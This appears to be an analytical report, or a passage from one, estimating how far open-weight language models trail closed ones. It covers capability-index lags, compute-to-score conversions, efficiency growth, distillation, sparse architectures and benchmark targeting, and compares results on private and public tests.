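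Two of these estimates include GLM-5.2, and their lags differ almost entirely because they use different reference points. Cloutier and colleagues started from GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and found a lag of 6 months before an open model beat it. The Artificial Analysis series gives a lag of 3.4 months because it starts from the first closed model to match GLM-5.2, which was GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Both lags are correct, since GLM-5.2 falls between the two closed models. Neither measures the distance to the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

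Lags measured on release day, like those in the Artificial Analysis series, also tend to be shorter than averages over all days, because they leave out the wait for the next open model. The shortest lag in that series is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which reached the level of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Epoch AI's average lags of 3.5 months for open models and 7 months for Chinese models both cover the period since 2023 and use the ECI. They probably differ mainly because of Llama 3.1 405B, an American model that shortens the lag of open models but not that of Chinese ones. The October 2025 estimate counted Llama as level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Llama's release in July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. Both estimates include a 14-month lag behind GPT-4, which ended in May 2024, but they weight it differently. An average over days counts every day of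 that lag, while an average over ECI levels counts each level once, however long it took to reach. The China estimate also uses a simpler rule, under which Kimi K2.5 would not have caught up with GPT-5 because it scores 1.8 points lower.

The October 2025 figure was uncertain, with 90 percent intervals of 1.1 to 5.3 months for the lag and 0 to 14 points for the gap. Epoch AI thought at the time that the latest gap looked too large, because new open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had too few benchmark results for an ECI score and were likely to beat DeepSeek-R1. But gpt-oss-120b scored lower, with 140.8 in May 2026 against 142.2 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1.

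Points on Epoch AI's index are not directly comparable between editions, because old scores change each time Epoch AI adds results and fits the index again. In October 2025, o3 was 5.8 points behind GPT-5. By May 2026 it was 2.7 points behind, although neither model had changed. The difference between Epoch AI's two estimates of the gap, 7 points and then 8, is therefore too small to show that the gap widened. Estimates in months are safer to compare, though Epoch AI's change from averaging over levels to averaging over days affects those as well.

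Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own four benchmarks, because they reject a single scale for all years. They set the best result on each benchmark to 100 and measure how long open models took to pass the first leading closed model of each era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. In the agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

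They conclude from this that the time to catch up halves with each era. That is a strong claim to base on three eras, and it depends on which closed model opens the third. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and did better on the same benchmarks. Counting from GPT-5.2, the time fell from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of less than a third. The result for the early era also depends on the choice of closed model. Open models needed until July 2024 to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched the much better GPT-4o, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. The authors chose the benchmarks partly by personal taste, and they say they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their composite.

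### Models that closed developers hold back

All of these lags start from the date a closed model became available, but its developer had the model before then. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable.

To compare what developers had rather than what the public could use, an analyst would add the closed developer's release delay to the lag and subtract the open developer's. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the company held GPT-5 before releasing it. If that delay was also 114 days, Kimi K2.5's score lag would rise from 173 days to 287, minus the time Moonshot AI held its own model. Cloutier and colleagues considered whether longer safety testing at the closed companies could explain why open models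 now catch up faster, but rejected the idea because such delays are not new. Their figures also show that the delay has become shorter.

Measuring the lag from a model's announcement instead of its release can add months. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from December 2025 with an ECI of 146.5, came out seven and a half months after o3's release but more than eleven months after its announcement. The longer figure is right only if the announced model was already as good as the released one.

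Other models have no release date. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has published figures for an internal model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2. That measure covers only the first phase of training, so it can't be converted into an ECI score. A model that outsiders can't test has too few public results to be in the index. Epoch AI gives this as one of two reasons its estimate may understate the lag. The other is that open models tend to do worse on private tests.

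Delays between training and release can't explain why the compute lag is so much longer than the score lag, though, because they affect both. The compute lag of Kimi K2.5 starts from the release of GPT-4. Starting from the end of GPT-4's training would add seven months, more than the 114 days would add to the score lag.

### The Bayesian version of the index

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the ECI. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, argue that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The Bayesian method starts with a wide range of possible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, then uses the benchmark scores to estimate how probable each value is. A model's ECI is now the average of its distribution, and its uncertainty interval covers the middle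 90 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed points on the scale, so they have no interval.

It is not yet clear whether this changes the lag. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists no new general estimate in the two weeks after the change, so the four-month estimate from May 2026 has no Bayesian counterpart as of 18 November. That estimate is also becoming outdated. The highest closed score in the May table was 159.4, for GPT-5.5 Pro. By October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra higher.

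The four-month figure is the most sensitive to the new method, because the 5 percent rule depends directly on how uncertain the scores are. If the Bayesian model makes the differences between models more certain, fewer open models will count as having caught up, and the lag will rise towards six months. The six-month figure would change only if the scores changed enough to reorder the models. Kimi K2.5 is less than a point ahead of o3, so a small change could reverse their order.

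## Converting a compute lag into a score lag

Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on the ECI and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.0, although Moonshot AI used about a quarter of GPT-4's estimated compute. Moonshot AI trained its model about three years later and could use better methods developed in the meantime. A score lag includes the effect of these improvements and a compute lag does not, so the two would differ even if open and closed developers were equally efficient at any given time.

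### Equal efficiency, unequal lags

Let g be the yearly growth of closed developers' training compute and h the yearly growth of efficiency, both in powers of ten. Growth of 5 times a year gives g = 0.70, and growth of 3 times a year gives h = 0.48. A model's effective compute is its training FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the methods available when it was trained. Two models with the same effective compute should get the same score.

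Closed developers' effective compute grows by g + h a year. An open model with a compute lag of L years has g × L powers of ten less compute than closed models of its own date. Its methods are as good as theirs, so that is its whole shortfall. Closed models needed (g × L) / (g + h) years to cover that distance, which gives the conversion:

score lag = compute lag × g / (g + h)

If an open developer is one year behind in compute and compute grows 5-fold a year, the developer has a fifth of its closed rivals' compute. If efficiency also grows 3-fold a year, the rivals' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so they were at the open model's level about seven months ago. If methods never improved, h would be zero and the compute lag would equal the score lag.

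The derivation assumes that compute and efficiency both grow at steady rates, and that scores rise by the same number of points each time effective compute grows tenfold. It also assumes that an improvement in methods saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one, and that open developers know everything closed developers know, with no delay.

### How fast efficiency improves

The usual figure of "about 3 times a year" comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study looked at 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The same paper cites a separate estimate by Gundlach and others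 of 3.2 times a year, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

Neither figure applies well to reasoning models. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, and only up to 2023, so it misses the gains developers have since made in later stages of training.

Ho and colleagues used ECI-style capability scores to get a newer figure, a 6-fold efficiency gain per year. They first estimated how much extra compute alone raises capability by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, since Meta used one recipe for each family. Then they took the best models of each date, subtracted the capability expected from their compute, and measured how fast the remainder rose.

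Their range is wide, from 1× to 50× per year, mostly because the first step relies on only four models in each of three families. Using only the Llama 2 slope gives 4× per year, while using only the Llama 3.1 slope gives 20×. They distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Fitting the slope to every model with a compute estimate gave 2.7× per year, which is probably too low because the fit attributes gains from later models' better methods to compute. A plain regression on compute and release date gave 20× per year.

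Converted to the ECI scale, the slope is about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or between 7 and 11 depending on the Llama family.

At the low end, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the progress that all developers share from what individual developers know. Shared progress raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the sample period, while frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether there is a single rate of progress. In its experiments, gains were much smaller in small training runs than in large ones. At the scale of 2023 models, 72 percent of the gain (in logarithms) came from replacing an older network design with the Transformer, and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training text. Both changes predate GPT-4, so they can't explain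 how Moonshot AI caught up with later closed models.

### The 16- to 60-fold estimates

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reports much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post on how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved score falls. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he set a series of score levels on the Artificial Analysis index and, for each level, drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before. In the median line, the required compute fell 16-fold a year. In a weighted average, it fell 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Scher chose the weights by judgement and set them to zero for the highest levels.

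Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the paper by Ho and colleagues, thought the method was unreliable. The rate was 2-fold a year at one score level and 30,000-fold a year at the level just below. Shah suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 caused the high results, since both were widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for poor efficiency. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a median of 16-fold a year and an average of 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection.

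He kept others: later models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and reasoning models spend more compute when they answer, so the saving in training compute overstates the saving for the whole system. Scher and Shah still ended up fairly close. Scher's overall estimate is that the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. Shah considers 3-fold too low for catching up. When both forecast the compute needed a year later to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Scher's forecast implied a 20-fold fall and Shah's a 13-fold fall.

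The conversion formula should also use only the progress that leaders and followers share, but a catch-up rate already includes some of the follower's advantage that the calculation is meant to isolate. Scher deliberately includes models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones, because followers do catch up that way, while Ho and colleagues exclude models they know to be distilled.

### From 34 months to 16 or 20

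With closed compute growing 5-fold a year, the 34-month compute lag converts as follows:

| Efficiency estimate | Gain per year | Predicted score lag |
|---|---|---|
| *Secret Sauce*, shared progress only | 7.5-fold in total, against 5,000-fold for compute | 27 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 20 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 16 months |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 12 months |
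| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 10 months |

The observed score lag is about six months. If efficiency grows 3- to 6-fold a year, better methods account for 14 to 18 of the 28 months between the compute lag and the score lag, leaving 10 to 14 months unexplained. For efficiency alone to account for the whole difference, it would have to grow about 1,800-fold a year, a rate nobody has proposed.

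*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a slightly different growth rate for compute, about 4-fold a year for the largest runs of the past decade, but using it shortens the predictions only to 19 and 15 months.

### If closed compute grew more slowly

The 5-fold rate may be the wrong one to use. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) calculates it from the five largest language-model training runs at each date, and the models from those runs often didn't have the best scores. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most about 1.55-fold a year.

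The main reason was that new reinforcement-learning methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. Until 2024, developers had typically used about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on everything after it. The newsletter Transformer adds that companies did not have enough chips to scale up pre-training while also serving customers and running experiments.

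If compute grows 1.55-fold a year, the formula converts a 34-month compute lag into a score lag of 10 months at the 3-fold efficiency rate and 7 months at the 6-fold rate. This would nearly eliminate the remainder.

But this misuses the formula, which assumes that closed compute equaled Kimi K2.5's at the start of the lag. GPT-4 had already used 3.6 times as much. Compute takes ten months to grow by that factor at 5-fold a year, and almost three years at 1.55-fold. It is safer to start from Kimi K2.5's compute shortfall. If closed compute rose 1.55-fold a year from GPT-4's level, it was about 13 times Kimi K2.5's by January 2026. If efficiency also grew 6-fold a year, closed developers' effective compute grew 9.3-fold a year and took 14 months to grow 13-fold. If efficiency grew 3-fold a year, it took 20 months. So slower compute growth alone removes only two months of the remainder, or none.

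Its indirect effect is larger. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 9 ECI points, the frontier's gain of 14 points a year, as measured by Epoch AI, implies that effective compute grew about 33-fold a year. If training compute grew only 1.55-fold a year, efficiency must have improved 21-fold a year, which is close to Scher's overall estimate. Closed models would then have covered the 13-fold difference in about nine months, or in six to ten months with the other slope values.

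This is probably the best single explanation of why the predicted lag is too long. Closed developers improved mostly through methods during this period, open developers could use the same methods, and the size of the largest runs mattered less than the 5-fold trend suggests. But much of the 21-fold rate presumably comes from the arrival of reasoning models, and a similar jump may not happen again. The explanation also rests on a guess about closed models released after August 2025, few of which have a compute figure.

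### What is left, in FLOP

Kimi K2.5 can be compared directly with GPT-5, the closed model used to measure its score lag, without assuming a growth trend for compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's compute is 11 times the figure for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 scores 1.8 points higher, which should require 1.6 times the compute if each tenfold increase adds 9 points. Kimi K2.5 also benefited from 173 more days of progress, which would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.3 at the 6-fold yearly rate. Dividing 11 by both factors leaves a gap of about 3-fold unexplained.

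If efficiency grows only 3-fold a year, the leftover factor is 4.3. At 21-fold growth it is 1.7, and at 60-fold nothing remains. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and a threefold error in it could also account for the central result. The gap left for other explanations is therefore fairly small. Kimi K2.5 appears to get around three times as much out of each counted FLOP as GPT-5's developers would have got at the same date.

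### Sparse models and long training runs

A sparse design like Kimi K2.5's, with 32 billion of a trillion parameters active, can store more information without needing more operations per token, so it can raise scores at the same training compute.

Meta's Llama 4 models come close to a natural experiment on sparsity. Scout and Maverick were released on the same day and both have 17 billion active parameters, but Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick 400 billion. In Epoch AI's table, Maverick scores 133.1 on 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Scout 130.6 on 4.1 × 10²⁴. Maverick therefore scored higher with about half the compute, which makes it about 3.5 times as efficient if each tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points. One pair of models with overlapping error ranges is weak evidence, and the two differ in more than the number of parameters, but the comparison suggests that sparsity can produce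 a difference of the right size.

If GPT-5 is as sparse as the open models, both sides gain equally and sparsity does not explain the factor of 3. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's size.

Training small models on very large amounts of text is a weaker explanation. Epoch AI found that recent open models used about 20 times more data per active parameter than was recommended by Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and text. Kimi K2.5 was trained on about 950 tokens per active parameter, compared with the recommended 20 or so. The recommendation was for models that use all their parameters, so it applies only loosely to sparse ones. But the ratio is meant to get the best performance from a given amount of training compute. Developers who train a small model for longer use more compute in training so that the finished model needs less to run. This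 practice explains why open models are small, but if anything it should lower their scores per training FLOP.

### Copied methods

Open developers can learn how closed models work from papers, from researchers who change jobs, and from experiments that reconstruct a rival's methods. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

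Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek released R1 34 days after OpenAI's o1 became available through the API. Epoch AI puts R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. R1 scores 3 points lower than o1. The same calculation as for GPT-5 leaves about a fourfold difference in efficiency.

Copying can't be the cause of it. The conversion formula already assumes that open developers have every closed method at once, and copying can at best make that assumption true. A delay makes the predicted score lag longer. If methods reach open developers d months late, the formula becomes:

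score lag = (g × compute lag + h × d) / (g + h)

Epoch AI points out that even a developer who understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run. With compute growing 5-fold and efficiency 6-fold a year, that delay adds 1.6 months to the score lag. Closed developers can also learn from open developers by reading their papers and inspecting their models.

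### Distillation

Learning from a closed model's outputs is different, because it gives followers something the leader did not have when training that model. Epoch AI considers this the most convincing explanation of how developers with little compute could keep up. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs.

Distillation requires little text by training standards. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. It tentatively estimates a "several-fold" gain from distillation across a broad range of tests. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Its developers used distillation among other techniques, and Epoch AI treats the result as an upper limit on the gain.

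The gains are larger and very uneven on narrow tests. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The model scored 52 to 55 percent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, compared with 3 percent after training on questions and final answers alone. On MATH, which is harder, the worked solutions raised the score only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent.

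A model's size also limits how much of a larger model's performance it can gain through distillation. When DeepSeek distilled R1, which scored 72% on GPQA Diamond, into smaller models, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 62% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 34%.

How much compute distillation saves depends on which training the analyst counts. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 matched Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with nearly 60,000 times less training compute. Epoch AI's figure for Qwen3-235B is 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a 60,000th of that is enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on fewer than 2 billion tokens. That could cover the distillation, but hardly the earlier training of the Qwen model that DeepSeek started from. If Alibaba trained that small model on as much text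 as the large one, about 36 trillion tokens, including its training brings the ratio below 3.

A similar problem affects the claim that on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades the student's own attempts word by word, is 50 to 100 times as efficient as reinforcement learning. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) traces the figure to a 2025 post by the company Thinking Machines, which inferred it from a 7- to 10-fold reduction in training steps and did not report GPU-hours separately for the two methods.

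Generating the teacher's text for Kimi K2.5 would take negligible compute. Producing 100 billion tokens with a model of 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3 percent of Kimi K2.5's training compute. Training the teacher takes far more, and the closed developer supplied that compute. Whether a share of it belongs in the student's total depends on the analyst's question. An analyst estimating how much compute the next open developer will need can leave it out, but one asking whether open developers could have reached the same level without closed models has to include it.

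### Reinforcement learning left out of the count

The compute counted for Kimi K2.5 includes little or no reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning to explain the whole factor of 3, Moonshot AI would have had to use another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on it, twice as much as it used for pre-training.

Figures for similar models make that unlikely. In Epoch AI's table, R1 used only 6 percent more training compute than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, and the May 2025 version of R1 used 21 percent more. Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Kimi K2, used 40 percent more than the original. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can expand reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, so its share in Kimi K2.5 could be larger. An extra 40 percent would reduce the factor of 3 to about 2.2 but leave the compute lag at 34 months, because Kimi K2.5 would still be well below GPT-4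 in training compute.

Closed models have uncounted compute as well. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the training of a larger model that generated data for it. OpenAI could have used GPT-4.5 to generate data for GPT-5. If it did, including GPT-4.5's training raises GPT-5's total from 6.6 × 10²⁵ to 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or from 11 to 77 times Kimi K2.5's. Counting all the compute behind both models could therefore make Kimi K2.5 look more efficient relative to GPT-5.

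### Real efficiency or missing compute?

A better method and unrecorded spending both raise the score for a given number of counted FLOP, so scores and compute figures alone can't separate them. Comparing models from the same developer helps, because the developer knows the same methods when training each one.

OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. It used about a thirteenth of GPT-5's estimated compute and scores 140.8, 9.2 points below GPT-5. At the slope from Ho and colleagues, a thirteenfold difference in compute should lower the score by 10.4 points. For this pair, then, compute accounts for the whole difference in scores.

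The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B used almost exactly as much compute as gpt-oss-120b (4.8 against 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and came out 11 days earlier. It scores 145.8, about 5 points higher, which corresponds to a 3.5-fold efficiency advantage, about the same as Kimi K2.5's over GPT-5. Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b are both open, so openness can't explain the difference. Alibaba may have had a better recipe, trained on more output from stronger models, used more uncounted compute, or aimed more closely at the benchmarks. The interval for gpt-oss-120b is 135 to 148, so part of the difference may also be noise.

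Deciding between these possibilities would require a developer's full records of its reinforcement learning, the origin of its synthetic data and its failed runs. Uneven scores across tests, like those in *The Distillation Game*, would also point to distillation or targeting, since a more efficient architecture should help with most tasks.

### Grok 4 and the factor of 86

Grok 4 seems to offer the most striking evidence for the efficiency of open models, since Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher with 1/86 of the compute. At equal efficiency, Grok 4's extra compute should have put it almost 18 points ahead. At the 6-fold yearly rate, the 202 days between the releases account for only a factor of 2.7, leaving a factor of 32 unexplained.

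This comparison is flawed because nearly half of the 86-fold compute gap, on a log scale, is between two closed models, Grok 4 and GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 just 29 days after Grok 4, and it scores 2.6 points higher with 7.6 times less compute. The remaining factor of 11 is the gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Ho and colleagues, who put the difference between Grok 4 and GPT-5 at about fivefold, warn that mistaking it for a month of algorithmic progress would imply a yearly rate of 5 to the power of 12.

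Grok 4 is not the only model that scores low for its compute. Grok 3 scores 2.9 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a week later and used less than a tenth of the compute. GPT-4.5 used more compute than Grok 3 and scores lower than both, though it was not a reasoning model, which puts it at a disadvantage on the ECI. Epoch AI considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 "probably also inefficient for their size", and *Secret Sauce* found that developers can differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need for the same capability. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is also speculative. Scher says the model used a lot of post-training compute, which the available estimates generally leave out.

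Other open models also score high for their compute, as Kimi K2.5 does. Within 16 days of Grok 4's release, Qwen3-235B came within 1.6 points of it with about a hundredth of the compute. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking all score between 144 and 147 with 4.2 to 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because four developers have similar results, an error in Moonshot AI's numbers is unlikely to explain the pattern. The gap therefore reflects inefficient closed runs plus either a real but much smaller open advantage or open-model compute figures that all leave out the same kinds of compute. GPT-5 is the better reference for measuring any open advantage.

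### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold deficit?

In April 2026, Epoch AI argued that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the deficit. Methods that help everyone equally leave the deficit unchanged, so only advantages that favour the developer with less compute matter. Better research is unlikely to be such an advantage, because testing new methods takes a lot of compute and some of the best methods save more in large runs than in small ones. Richer companies also pay researchers more. An early-career researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Copying doesn't clearly favour the smaller developer either, since leaders can copy its methods too. Distillation, which trains a "student" model on a stronger model's outputs, narrows the deficit several-fold but probably doesn't close it. Leading developers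 could also keep their best models to themselves, and a student still needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

Kimi K2.5 fits Epoch AI's argument, even though it came within 2 points of GPT-5 on an eleventh of the compute. It did so almost six months after GPT-5, when the best closed model in Epoch AI's table was GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.2, 6 points ahead of Kimi K2.5. If GPT-5.2 Pro used about as much compute as GPT-5, a prediction based only on compute would have put Kimi K2.5 10 points behind. On that assumption, Kimi K2.5 had made up a factor of about 2.5 of the 11-fold difference in compute.

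The average gap of 8 points since January 2026 fits as well. It corresponds to roughly a sevenfold difference in compute at equal efficiency.

There are reasons to doubt this argument. Epoch AI itself calls its evidence limited and does not rule out another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models, which could help a developer with little compute gain a lot in a short time. The argument is also about companies' total compute, for which Epoch AI has little data, while the figures here are for single training runs. The 61-fold spread in *Secret Sauce* shows that developers can differ by more than tenfold, although the study concludes that compute is the main driver at the frontier.

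In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that OpenAI's next flagship would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. If closed developers' training compute returns to 5-fold growth while open developers' compute keeps growing at the 2.2-fold rate of DeepSeek's last two generations, the score gap should widen by about 3 ECI points a year, unless open developers find efficiency gains that closed developers can't use.

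## Checking whether benchmark targeting shortens the score lag

Kimi K2.5's score lag of about six months is too short if Moonshot AI trained for the tests more than OpenAI did.

### How targeting works

Public benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers. A developer who collects web text for training will pick up some of the questions unless someone filters them out, and the model can then recall an answer instead of working it out.

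Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can easily raise public scores by building reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) that closely mimic a benchmark's tasks. The model gets better at those tasks, but not necessarily at others. Filtering test questions out of the training data can't prevent this, because the practice tasks only imitate them.

Developers can gain points without extra training by saving many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and releasing the one with the best public scores. On a 200-question test, a model whose true level is 70 percent has a chance error of about 3 points either way. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will score about 5 points too high on average. Real checkpoints come from the same training run and tend to miss the same questions, so the gain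 is smaller.

Closed developers can do all of this as well. If targeting adds the same number of points to every model, open models still reach each closed model's score on the same date, and the lag doesn't change. Only the difference counts:

months taken off the lag = 12 × (open models' extra points − closed models' extra points) / yearly rise of the closed frontier

The closed frontier rises 14 ECI points a year, so benchmark targeting would have to raise open models' scores by 2 points more than closed models' scores to shorten the lag by 1.7 months, and by 4.7 points more to shorten it by four months.

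Timing can give open models such an advantage even if their developers behave the same way as closed developers. An open model is tested months after the closed model whose score it matches, and by then more of the questions are on the web.

### Seventeen benchmarks, eight of them private

Developers can't download the questions of a private benchmark, so targeting should raise scores less on private benchmarks than on public ones. The 2026 LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* therefore measures the lag separately on eight private and nine public benchmarks, with about 110 data points in total.

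For most benchmarks, the lag is measured at thresholds spaced 5 percentage points apart. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. If the same two models appear at several thresholds of one benchmark, that pair counts only once.

No benchmark covers every model, so the first model recorded passing a threshold may not have been the first to pass it. The authors had Claude Opus 4.7 reject a data point if it judged that an untested model would have changed the lag significantly. They overruled some of its rejections but none of its acceptances.

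The measured lag was 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. It was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. More targeting by open developers should have shortened the lag on public tests relative to private ones, but the lag followed much the same path on both, so increased targeting is unlikely to have caused the earlier shortening.

The growth may not extend to every field, either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated open models' lag in cyber capabilities at six to ten months in early 2025 and at four to seven months in a later analysis.

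### What the comments clarified

One commenter asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind in one data point when Grok 4, which beat it on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, was less than seven months older. An author replied that K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind. K2.5 had passed a score that a closed model had reached ten months earlier, and the study assigns every lag to the release date of the open model that ended it.

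The study's average therefore covers every level an open model passes on the way to its final score, and the lower levels have longer lags. This matters most on tests with few open models, because each new model is likely to pass several levels at once. If private tests cover fewer open models than public ones, which seems likely, some of the difference between the two lags comes from sparse testing. The study's rule for rejecting data points should catch the worst cases but not all of them.

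DeepSeek V4 Pro had no official ARC-AGI-2 score, so the commenter asked what a score of 40 or 52 percent would do. The commenter estimated that it would add lags of about five months behind closed models from November 2025 and eight to nine months behind an older one. The author agreed that such scores could affect the results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measured 46 percent, but the author was reluctant to use that figure because CAISI ran the test under different settings.

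The study also acknowledges a bias that it does not correct. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances at a lucky run, and the lag looks longer than it is.

### Poor hosting and leaky private tests

Sending private questions to a Chinese developer's own API could expose them, so the teams behind WeirdML, FrontierMath and the time-horizon tests of the evaluation organisation METR run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. But these hosts don't always run a model properly. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that they compress the weights and rewrite parts of the software to save money and time, and sometimes introduce bugs. In August, Willison (2025) pointed out that gpt-oss-120b's results on a mathematics competition differed surprisingly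 between hosts (*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). Moonshot AI had the same problem with Kimi K2 and released a tool for checking hosts (*K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*).

Bad hosting would lower open models' scores mainly on private tests, and the LessWrong study found this pattern. The study acknowledges that bad hosting may inflate the lag on private tests, and that comparing several hosts helps but can't rule out small losses.

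Closed developers also have more access to some private tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. For the two ARC-AGI tests, evaluators send the questions to each closed developer's own API but use outside hosts for open models. Any benefit from this exposure goes to closed models and makes the lag look longer. The exposure affects four of the eight private benchmarks, the two ARC-AGI tests and FrontierMath, which counts as two because the study lists its hardest tier separately.

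WeirdML and METR's tests don't have this problem, and both still show long lags. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier WeirdML analysis, found that open models had not matched o1's advance on that test after 11 months. In November 2025, METR estimated that Kimi K2 could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 58 minutes. A commenter on the LessWrong study called this on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then eight to nine months old. Poor hosting may still have affected the results of both tests.

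### Self-reported scores and different subjects

Self-reported scores are mostly a problem for the public benchmarks. About 70 percent of the scores for the arithmetic test GSM8K, and most of those for the general-knowledge test MMLU, come from developers' own reports, but both tests matter mainly for the early years. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, is more relevant to the current lag. Epoch AI's data for it had almost no open Chinese models. Five scores added from public or self-reported sources account for every threshold an open model passed first. If independent testing gave lower scores, the public lag would grow and move closer to the private lag.

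The public and private tests also cover different subjects. The public ones mostly cover exam questions, competition mathematics and programming, while the private ones include visual puzzles, trick questions and research mathematics. Reasoning has a clearly longer lag than the study's other categories, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the data can't show whether the subject or the secrecy is responsible. According to the study, secrecy is probably the more important factor. A better check would compare public and private tests in the same subject.

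### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro made such a comparison possible. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, which removed the hosting problem, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond.

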